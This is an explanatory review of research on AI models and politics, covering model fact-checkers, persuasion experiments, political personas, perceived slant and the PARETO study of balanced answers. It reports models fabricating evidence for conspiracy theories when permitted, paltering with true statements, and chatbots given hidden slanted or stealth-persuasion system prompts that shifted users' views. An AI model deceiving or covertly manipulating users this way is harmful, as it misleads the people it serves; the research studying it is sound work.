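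To defend the scores, Lin and colleagues asked 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans whether they agreed with Sonar's evaluations of 80 passages. The average response leaned toward agreement for every passage, which makes a gross partisan bias less likely. However, participants saw Sonar's verdict before they responded, and people may accept a plausible verdict that they wouldn't have reached themselves.

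The researchers also compared a newer version of Sonar with three professional fact-checkers on 207 online articles. Sonar's scores correlated at 0.79 with the professionals' average, while the professionals' scores correlated with each other at 0.62. When all three professionals agreed, Sonar scored a randomly chosen true article above a randomly chosen article from the rest 97% of the time. On articles that divided the professionals, this fell to 79%. Many claims in political arguments are similarly divisive, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to Sonar's performance on them.

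*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on 18 years of political claims and found that the standard ones, including those with reasoning, were poor at reproducing professional fact-checkers' verdicts. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the high correlations, because a model can rank claims in roughly the right order and still give the wrong verdict on many of them.

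Model fact-checkers are therefore most useful for comparing large numbers of answers written under different prompts, because many of their mistakes will affect each set of answers alike. Their verdict on a single claim is weaker evidence. Checking claims one at a time also can't show what an answer has left out, and checking for omissions, as Sonar sometimes did, requires a judgment about which missing facts matter.

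### Instructions to tell the truth

A prompt can make a one-sided answer much more accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. Fact-checking classified 91% of the theories as false. In one experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to treat accuracy and persuasion as joint goals. The table shows the share of claims that scored below 40 out of 100.

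| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The instruction removed about three quarters of the false claims in favour of the theories. The three rows come from separate experiments with different participants, but differences in recruitment are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But the gap may overstate the benefit for ordinary use, because Costello and colleagues describe their other prompts as allowing the model to lie. Someone who just asks for a persuasive essay doesn't give it that permission.

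The instruction also made GPT-4o less likely to argue the side it was assigned. It failed to support the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began to present accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. When nearly all the evidence is on one side, a model can't always defend the other side truthfully.

Costello and colleagues then tested four newer models, this time with explicit permission to invent evidence.

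| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False claims when told to argue for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory. The other three models mostly complied, and Grok and Gemini relied almost entirely on false claims. These results show how models respond when invited to deceive, so they are a poor estimate of the errors in an ordinary debate speech. But they show that safeguards in early 2026 differed widely between companies, and that a capable model can refuse to fabricate evidence even when the prompt allows it. All four companies have since released newer models.

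Even with the truth instruction, conversations in support of the theories still raised belief in them a little. The same was true in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a model might describe a real government programme that once operated in secret, which would pass a fact-check, and let the user wrongly infer that another one exists.

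Telling a model to be truthful therefore works well against invented evidence but less well against selective use of evidence. The instruction may also need to be explicit. Lin and colleagues asked for a "fact-based" approach and still found a large gap between the candidates, although their experiment differed from this one in too many ways to show that the wording was responsible.

### Whether the errors themselves persuade

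If false claims made arguments more convincing, anyone who wanted a persuasive model would have a reason to tolerate them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether they do by telling the largest Llama 3.1 model to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than with the normal information prompt, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. Their stronger evidence comes from comparing conditions with the same number of claims, where those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

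Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had similar results. They compared models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. The total number of checkable claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between 13 conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the other person thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

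Inaccurate claims therefore seem to persuade about as well as accurate ones, which suggests that the errors are a by-product of supplying many facts. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

The conspiracy experiments suggest an exception. Even when GPT-4o followed instructions both to be truthful and to argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect. The number of relevant claims per conversation barely changed, from 12.6 to 12.0, so a shortage of claims can't explain the drop. The policy questions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments have real evidence on both sides, so a model can replace a false claim with an equally persuasive true one. A model arguing for a false theory has fewer persuasive true claims to use. False claims may therefore add little to a case for higher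 taxes but a lot to a case that the moon landing was faked.

How persuasive false arguments are also depends on what people already know. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that models were equally persuasive arguing for truth and for falsehood when people had little confidence in their own answer. Arguments for falsehood were relatively less persuasive to people who were already confident in the truth. Everyone in Costello and colleagues' experiments was unsure about the theory they discussed, so better-informed people might have resisted the false claims more.

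### Political personas on tasks with right answers

A stance instruction could also reduce accuracy by making the model worse at reasoning. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that personas had large effects of this kind on models of that period. On a wide range of reasoning tests, models scored 33% lower on average when given the persona of a physically disabled person than when given that of an able-bodied person, although disability was irrelevant to the questions. The models had apparently acted out a stereotype. This suggests that personas in general can impair reasoning, but those models are now very old, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of political views.

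Political personas might cause a more specific problem called motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four studies of motivated reasoning with ten models that had no persona. The original studies used cues such as party endorsements to change how people judged policies and arguments. The models' responses to the same cues didn't correlate strongly with people's in any of the four studies.

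Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, in which models with personas did show biases similar to motivated reasoning. If both sets of results hold, the persona introduces the bias. But the comparison is uncertain because several of the ten models declined to answer so often that the researchers had to drop them from parts of the analysis. The four studies also measured opinions and ratings of arguments, which have no correct answer.

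*Navigating the digital spectrum* used tasks with an answer key. In one, eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models decided whether the sentiment towards each of 30 topics was positive or negative. Left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian personas each lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points, while a centrist persona lowered it by about 3. With 30 topics, a 10-point drop means three more wrong answers.

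In the other task, the models had to recognise hate speech. Personas had a statistically significant but modest effect on how likely the models were to call a passage hateful. Performance varied more with the size of the model and the group the passage was about.

The drop in the sentiment task may reflect role-playing rather than worse reasoning. A model playing a committed libertarian may call a topic negative because the character would dislike it, even if the model could identify the expected answer without the persona. The differences between personas were also greater in larger models, which were better at following political roles on the questionnaire. This pattern fits role-playing better than confusion. Researchers could check by asking the model to answer in character and also to state which answer the key lists as correct. If the second answer remained accurate, the persona would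 have changed what the model wrote without damaging its ability to do the task.

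## Do people judge neutral and balanced answers to be fairer?

Americans usually see less slant in an answer when the prompt tells the model to be neutral, and people on both sides of a political issue approve of balanced answers almost equally. However, people approve slightly more of an answer that argues only for their own side than of a balanced one, and on average they rate it at least as fair. The evidence comes mainly from two large experiments on US politics, in which people judged answers without knowing which model had written them.

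### How readers judged default answers

The Washington Post took its 30 questions from a study that Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall released in May 2025. They put political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to 10,007 Americans in pairs. As Grimmer describes the task in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, people said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and then gave the direction of the bias. The study collected 180,126 judgments, or 18 per person.

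The researchers averaged these judgments into a slant score for each model, where a negative score means a tilt towards Democrats. Fox Business reports the scores of two models.

| Model | Average slant | Topics tilted to Democrats | Topics tilted to Republicans | Topics with no slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | −0.17 | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.02 | 6 | 3 | 21 |

A score near zero can mean that most readers saw no slant, or that readers who saw a left slant and readers who saw a right slant cancelled each other out. Gemini showed no overall slant on 21 of the 30 topics, so its score doesn't come mainly from left-slanted topics offsetting right-slanted ones. But each topic's result is also an average, so readers could still have disagreed about the slant within a topic.

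On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a left slant in those of seven.

The Democrats' judgments are more informative than the Republicans'. People with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. That effect alone would have led Republicans to see a left slant and Democrats to see a right slant in the same answers. Most Democrats' averages also pointed left, so something in the text probably did too. Republicans still saw a larger slant than Democrats did, so the perceived slant also depended partly on the reader. Westwood has called political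 neutrality "a moving target" for this reason, according to the Hoover Institution.

The three researchers repeated the exercise with the main models available in late summer 2025 and found the same pattern, though weaker. Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Readers judged Grok the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable tilt.

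Readers may have mistaken accurate information for slant. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this is unlikely because most of their topics turn on competing values. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition because executions allow no second chance and life always has value. The answer mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence, and readers placed it on the left. They placed an answer from Amazon's Nova model on the right. Readers could make both judgments without disputing any facts. This argument is weaker for topics such as tariffs, where economists have a lot of evidence about the effects.

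### What an instruction to be neutral changed

The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance and had people judge the new answers. Perceived slant fell, most sharply among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Readers also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and trusted them more. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in the future.

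Republicans had perceived the largest slant in the default answers, so they had the most room to see an improvement. The instruction would probably have less effect on a model that covers both sides by default, as Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly did in the Post's audit.

The new answers used more words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". One of Google's models acknowledged uncertainty about the death penalty, gave strong arguments for each side, and concluded that there was no widespread consensus and that the states remained divided. Compared with the Alibaba model's answer, that answer adds a second side, uses more cautious wording, and ends with a statement about public opinion instead of a recommendation. The experiment shows that these changes together reduced perceived slant, but it can't show which of them was responsible.

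Hall's later account adds that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they judged unslanted. Each party also rated answers slanted towards it more highly than the other party did, but still below the unslanted ones. Hall takes this as evidence that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. However, a reader who dislikes an answer for some other reason, such as clumsy writing, may be more likely to call it slanted. The neutrality experiment is better evidence on this point, because the researchers changed the prompt and observed the effect on ratings.

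Readers outside an experiment usually know which chatbot they are using, and its reputation can affect how they judge it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message that the model was biased against their party. Afterwards, they trusted AI less and were less willing to use it than people who had read a neutral message. Making a chatbot's answers more balanced may therefore do little to improve trust among people who have already heard that its developer is biased.

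### Predicting perceived slant with a model

Asking thousands of people to judge answers is slow and expensive, so a model that could predict their judgments would be useful. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. The same models could write more neutrally when told to, so a model can produce an answer that readers find neutral even if it can't reliably identify one.

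This limits what Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluations can show about readers' views, because both use model graders. Hall also objects that the public has little reason to trust companies that grade their own products, even if the grading is accurate.

The problem is greatest when the slant is small. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (November 2026) reported preliminary results from 160 American users who had asked ChatGPT about the midterms, with its memory of their earlier conversations switched on and off. Two model graders, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican). Switching memory on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. An answer with memory and one without typically differed by only about a tenth of a point more on the seven-point scale than two answers without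 memory did.

The graders didn't know which answers used memory, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that memory changes the text. It is weak evidence about perceived slant, since a reader might not notice a difference of a tenth of a point.

The poor predictions came from models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. Stray and colleagues suggest building simulated survey respondents and checking them against the ratings in their study, which they published as the PARETO dataset.

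### Neutrality as approval from both sides

An answer can have no perceived slant and still be useless, as when a model refuses to discuss the death penalty. Stray and colleagues criticise measuring slant alone for this reason, and propose that a neutral answer should win as much approval as possible from people who disagree with each other.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) defines a neutral answer as one that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on both sides. Stray calls this maximum equal approval. He arrived at it after rejecting some simpler ideas. A model that never changed anyone's mind would have to hide any fact that might do so, and an accurate model could still mislead people through its selection of true statements. He also considers "objectivity" too unclear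 to build on.

The formal version starts with a prompt *x* and a possible answer *y*. The approval scores from the two sides are *s*₁(*x*, *y*) and *s*₂(*x*, *y*). An answer is on the Pareto frontier, written *P*(*x*), if no other answer would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. The answer with maximum equal approval, *y*\*, is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two scores:

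*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, for *y* in *P*(*x*)

Here "arg min" means the answer with the smallest gap. Without the frontier condition, an answer that everyone hated would count as perfectly neutral, because the gap between two scores of zero is zero.

Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. If the frontier is continuous and includes some answers that each side approves of more than the other does, it must cross the line of equal approval exactly once. Minimising the gap between the two scores, whether measured as a difference or a ratio, then picks the answer at that crossing, and so does maximising the lower score. In practice, researchers can test only a few answers, so the three rules could pick different ones.

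Stray and colleagues defend equality partly with John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy in society. Someone who didn't know which side of the abortion debate they would be on would have no reason to favour either. Their other argument, a practical one, is that mediators stay neutral to keep both parties' trust, and a chatbot that both sides trusted would give opponents a shared source of information. Stray and colleagues don't think every model has to be neutral, and they accept that there are good reasons to build some for advocacy.

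One objection is that equal treatment can preserve an unequal status quo when one side has more power. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a minority as much weight as a majority, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. This reply is less convincing when the group with little power is large.

It is also unclear who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest choosing a number of positions, *k*, and guaranteeing representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With four positions and 1,000 people, a group of 250 would be guaranteed representation, but a group of 200 would not. This rule depends on how many people hold a view, not on how good it is.

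Approval can also depend on things unrelated to the answer. Suppose that one side distrusts AI and scores every answer 0.1 lower than it otherwise would. The two sides would then differ in their approval of a perfectly even answer, and would approve equally of an answer that favoured the distrustful side. The PARETO results suggest that, on average, this hardly happens in practice.

### How balanced answers compared with the alternatives

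The PARETO study, from May 2026, covered 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. For each issue, Stray and colleagues adapted ten user questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for a policy to strongly against it. One of the milder slanted questions is "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

Five models gave default answers to every question. GPT-5.4 also wrote a one-sided answer for each side and a balanced one. For the one-sided answers, the researchers told it to state arguments as facts without attributing them to supporters. For the balanced answer, they had it shorten its two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length. The balanced answer opened by acknowledging more than one view and closed by describing the trade-offs without taking a side. Each side's paragraph came first for half of the questions.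 All the answers were about 150 words long, and the researchers removed formatting such as bold type and headings, so neither length nor layout can explain much of the difference in ratings.

Each of the 7,434 participants gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. "Strongly disagree" counted as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5 and "strongly agree" as 1. The table shows average approval scores across the 20 issues, with participants grouped by their position on the issue rather than by party.

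| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap | Issues on which it was on the frontier | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 15 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 10 | 0 |
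| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 14 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 17 | 12 |

(Some gaps differ slightly from the scores beside them because of rounding.)

The averages illustrate the definition, although the researchers applied it to each issue separately. Grok's answer and the balanced answer have the same small gap, but both sides rated the balanced answer 0.08 higher, so Grok's is not on the frontier. GPT-5.4's default answer is on the frontier because liberals preferred only the liberal answer to it, and conservatives liked that one much less. Of the answers on the frontier, the balanced one has the smallest gap. It also won on 12 of the 20 issues when the researchers measured the gap as a ratio or chose the answer whose lower score was highest.

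The balanced answer scored 0.08 higher than the same model's default among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. Compared with Claude's default, it scored 0.04 higher among conservatives and 0.01 lower among liberals. A good default answer can therefore come close to a carefully constructed balanced one, at least on average.

Averages across issues can hide opposite tilts. Grok's answers were more popular with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. Its overall gap was 0.01 partly because these tilts cancelled out. Most of the default answers on school vouchers and hate speech were also more popular with conservatives, so the liberal lean was not uniform.

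In late summer 2025, Hall's readers saw Grok as the most left-leaning of the main models and Gemini as neutral. In PARETO, liberals and conservatives approved of Grok's answers almost equally, while liberals approved of Gemini's more than conservatives did. The two studies tested different versions of both models on different questions. Hall's study also measured perceived slant, while PARETO measured approval, and an answer with no obvious partisan slant can still please one side more than the other.

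The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Only about 186 people, divided between two sides, read each type of answer on each issue, so chance could easily determine which of two similar answers had the smaller gap. Participants were paid volunteers from an online platform. The researchers recruited slightly more conservatives than liberals, and had to raise the payment to find enough of them.

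### What balance costs people who have a side

People who hold a position might abandon a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with them. Stray and colleagues estimated how tempting this would be by comparing readers' approval of answers that argued for their own side with their approval of balanced answers. Conservatives' approval was 0.74 for answers on their side and 0.68 for balanced ones, and liberals' approval was 0.75 and 0.69, respectively.

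A drop of 0.06 is about a quarter of a step on the five-point scale, as if 24 readers in every 100 moved down one step, for example from "agree" to "neither agree nor disagree", and the rest didn't change. Ratings dropped much more, by about 0.27 in either group, when the answer argued for the opposing side. A company that doesn't know a user's politics therefore risks a much larger drop by guessing than by giving a balanced answer.

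On two issues, balance lowered approval much more. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than of the conservative one, and liberals' approval of the balanced answer on moving police funding to social services was 14% lower than of the liberal one. Stray and colleagues think these readers objected to the other side being included at all, since both sides got paragraphs of equal length. That is plausible, particularly for people who believe that abortion kills a child and don't see the question as a trade-off. But paragraphs of equal length aren't necessarily equally good, and shortening an argument could also remove the reason that mattered most to its supporters.

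Participants also explained in writing what they liked and disliked. The researchers counted an answer as disliked if its average rating across the seven statements was 0.25 or less. By this standard, participants disliked 4% of balanced answers, 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. A model then sorted the comments by the reasons people gave.

Among readers who disliked a balanced answer, 20% complained of unclear writing and about 10% complained of false balance, or "both-sidesism". One wrote, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." About 4% of balanced answers got a very low rating, so only about 0.4% got both a very low rating and a complaint of false balance (0.04 × 0.10). The share of readers with such doubts is probably higher, because this count leaves out everyone who gave a middling score.

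Of the readers who disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided or unbalanced, almost the same share as for default answers (49%). Some may have seen bias in any text that presented their opponents' views, as the hostile media effect would predict. Others may have thought that the answer left out their side's best argument. A model sorted the comments without seeing the answers, so its results don't show which complaints were justified.

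Balance could lower approval by more than 0.06 in real use. Participants imagined an AI answering somebody else's question, and a person who types an angry question about deportation may want agreement more than a paid volunteer does. Answers to charged questions got lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially for default answers. On the other hand, a user who returns many times might value a chatbot that points out the weaknesses of their position. A single rating can't measure either effect.

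### Why a fair answer may not be an accurate one

People don't seem to judge approval, fairness and bias separately. All seven statements in PARETO correlated positively with one another. The correlations were weakest for "This AI response is biased against my view", whose scores the researchers reversed because agreement was a criticism. Psychologists have found that reversed questions are harder to answer consistently, so the weaker correlations may not mean that people judge bias separately.

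Other evidence supports this. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people rated a model on seven scales, which had an average correlation of 0.78. The researchers merged the scales into a single measure of how favourably a person saw the model. Stray and colleagues cite similar results from research on news, where readers' ratings of an article's accuracy, honesty, fairness and completeness mostly reflect one underlying opinion of it.

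Readers rated an answer that presented only their own side's arguments, as plain facts, at least as fair as a balanced answer. On average, agreement that the answer was "fair" was no more than 2% lower for the balanced one. If readers had taken "fair" to mean giving both sides a hearing, the balanced answer should have scored far higher. Many apparently used the word to mean something closer to "reasonable" or "right".

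A high fairness rating from one side is weak evidence that an answer is balanced, because a one-sided answer can also get one. High ratings from both sides are much stronger evidence, since the one-sided answers scored below 0.5 for approval among people on the opposing side.

Even agreement between the two sides doesn't show that an answer is accurate. None of the seven statements was about whether the answer was true, and Stray and colleagues chose questions of value that have no single correct answer. They hope that seeking approval from both sides would also push models towards the facts, because readers would object to misleading arguments from their opponents, but they leave this question for future research. This would require readers to recognise false claims, and participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues showed little sign of doing so.

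The written comments suggest that readers see answers as accurate when they already like them. Among people who liked a one-sided answer, 26% called it accurate or trustworthy, compared with 13% of those who liked a balanced one. Most people who like a one-sided answer presumably agree with it. The balanced answers were shortened from the same one-sided texts, so they are unlikely to contain many new errors.

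What people expect of a model also affects their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people read a web page that described one of six models accurately, oversold it or undersold it, and then work on three tasks with that model. The description still influenced their ratings after they had used the model. The researchers conclude that users' ratings measure expectations at least as much as the model. PARETO kept the models anonymous, which removes the effect of differences in their reputations, but not the effect of a reader's general opinion of AI.

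Hall suggests that readers might also see bias in a model that just tells them the facts, and he and his co-authors plan to test how people judge answers to questions where the facts are clear. If he is right, training a model only to raise fairness ratings could make it soften true statements that one party dislikes.

### Balance or hedging?

A reader may rate an answer as having "no slant" because it makes a good case for each side or because it avoids saying anything definite. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* raises the same problem about scores in the middle of a political scale, which could come from a range of perspectives, a consistently centrist view or equivocation.

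These invented sentences on the death penalty separate the two features:

| | Plain wording | Hedged wording |
|---|---|---|
| One side | Executions kill innocent people. | Executions may sometimes kill innocent people, though this is a complex issue. |
| Both sides | Executions kill innocent people. They also give victims' families justice. | Executions may sometimes kill innocent people, but some feel that they can offer families a form of justice. |

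The neutrality instruction that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tested produced more cautious wording, and at least some of the answers also gave a second side, so their result is consistent with readers rewarding either balance or hedging. If readers reward balance, adding a second side should reduce perceived slant even when the wording is plain, whereas if they reward hedging, more cautious wording should reduce it even in a one-sided answer.

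PARETO provides better evidence for balance. The arguments in its balanced answers came from texts that GPT-5.4 had written in a declarative tone, so the middle paragraphs probably contained little hedging. The comments from people who liked an answer also favour this explanation:

| Reason for liking the answer | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents both sides even-handedly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
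| Acknowledges nuance, trade-offs and uncertainty | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Has a respectful, neutral tone | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Takes a reasoned position | 20% | 26% | 9% |

Readers praised balanced answers for even-handedness more than twice as often as default answers, but praised them for nuance and uncertainty slightly less often. If readers had mainly been rewarding hedges, we would expect both kinds of praise to rise. But every balanced answer opened and closed by acknowledging disagreement, which may have influenced ratings without readers realizing it. The percentages also cover only readers who liked the answer, so they can't show what caused readers to like it.

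Some readers clearly prefer a model that takes a position. One participant praised Grok for answering a question on gun control immediately, "without trying to sugar-coat it". A fifth of the people who liked a default answer cited its reasoned position as one of the things they liked. To measure how common this preference is, researchers could show people all four versions in the invented example at full length, assigned at random, and ask about both slant and usefulness. An answer that hedged everything might rate well on slant but badly on usefulness, and researchers would miss this if they asked only about slant.

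## Do people notice a prompted stance, and does it change their minds?

People often miss a political slant that a prompt has given a model, and talking with such a model can shift their opinions whether or not they notice the slant. The shifts are largest when people discuss the topic itself with the model. Opinions barely moved when a slanted chatbot could raise its topic only occasionally over eight weeks of ordinary use. Telling people beforehand that a model is meant to persuade them weakens its effect in conversation, but a warning did not protect people who wrote with a slanted autocomplete tool.

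### Why noticing and influence can differ

Readers can notice a slant only if they have something to compare the answer with, such as the arguments it left out, but the answer can change their minds without that comparison. Suppose a hidden instruction makes a chatbot's answer about the death penalty dwell on wrongful convictions. Someone who has never thought much about the topic can't tell what is missing, and may move towards abolition while calling the answer fair. A committed supporter of the death penalty would probably spot the omission at once, because the missing arguments are the ones they know best.

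Readers who notice a slant may still be influenced by it. Someone who suspects that an answer leans left still has to decide how far to discount it, and a point about wrongful convictions, for example, is just as sound if someone instructed the model to make it.

### A model with a hidden political instruction

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured whether a slanted model influenced people and whether they noticed the slant. They randomly assigned 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Their software created the slant by adding hidden text to each message a participant sent. Participants knew only that they would be using AI language models.

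In one task, people gave their opinions on two obscure topics before and after asking the model about them. Liberals usually support one of the topics (such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a US wildlife law), and conservatives usually support the other (such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage). The table shows the regression results converted to odds ratios, relative to the neutral model. A ratio of 2 means the slanted model doubled the odds of a larger shift in opinion toward its side.

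| Topic | Participants | Liberal model | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular with conservatives | Democrats | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Popular with conservatives | Republicans | 2.2 | No clear effect |
| Popular with liberals | Democrats | No clear effect | 4.2 |
| Popular with liberals | Republicans | No clear effect | 4.1 |

Fisher and colleagues think that the conservative model had no clear effect on Republicans in the second row because they already agreed with it. The neutral model's own effect explains the other two null results. On the topics popular with liberals, it moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, which left the liberal model little to add. The neutral model had this influence even though it refused to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass propositions.

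In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They sent the model a first plan for feedback, discussed it and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Twelve of the 16 comparisons with the neutral model were statistically significant. In all four exceptions, the model's slant opposed the participant's party, so people moved against their own side, but less consistently than towards it.

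Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a slanted model said it was likely or definitely biased, with no difference between the parties. The views of those who noticed the slant had shifted about as much as the views of those who didn't. This is weak evidence that noticing the slant doesn't protect people from it, because only about 100 people noticed and the researchers couldn't assign people to notice. The 54% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people call a neutral model biased.

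The slant may have been hard to spot because it lay in what the model emphasised rather than in its persuasive techniques. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the techniques in the budget conversations and found no significant difference between the conservative, liberal and neutral versions. All three relied on appeals to values and authority, for example. But the conservative model talked more about security, and the liberal model more about fairness and equality.

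### Influence from models with no stance instruction

A model can also shift opinions when nobody has told it to take a side. The best-known early evidence of this comes from *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024). When Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates for the 2024 election, 695 registered US voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo for five exchanges. The prompt did not ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three favoured Biden.

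Each voter divided 100 points of support between the two men before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, while his lead in votes grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The lead grew more because the researchers counted anyone who gave Biden over 50 points as his voter, so an undecided person who moved from 50 to 55 counted as a new vote for him. By a more cautious estimate, which uses 240 people who wrote down their political thoughts instead as a comparison group, the three models raised Biden's support by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

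Of the three models, Llama 3 had the strongest slant and moved undecided voters most, from 50 to 57 points for Biden. But it moved Trump supporters least, from 6.8 to 7.6, while GPT-4, the least slanted, moved them from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters complained of an obvious left-wing slant and ended up supporting him more firmly. An obvious slant may therefore persuade undecided people but not opponents, though the correlation among Trump supporters was too weak to establish this.

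A later study separated the influence of a model's default answer from the influence of an instruction. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, all factually accurate. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the slanted versions, they gave it a set of liberal or conservative opinions from survey data. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

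| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

(The difference for the liberal summaries reflects unrounded averages.)

The default summaries moved readers about half as far as the liberal ones. Liberals, moderates and conservatives all responded to the liberal summaries, but only conservatives clearly responded to the conservative ones. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have worked against the model's tendency. Frantzi and colleagues suggested much the same about the case against feminism.

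The result for the default summaries is the less certain of the two. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately, and Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline. Both events involved left-wing movements, although GPT-4o's default summaries also had a liberal framing for a wide range of other events, including anti-union protests.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

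These experiments all presented people with a political topic, when they might otherwise go weeks without raising one. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they changed one group's system prompt so that the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation.

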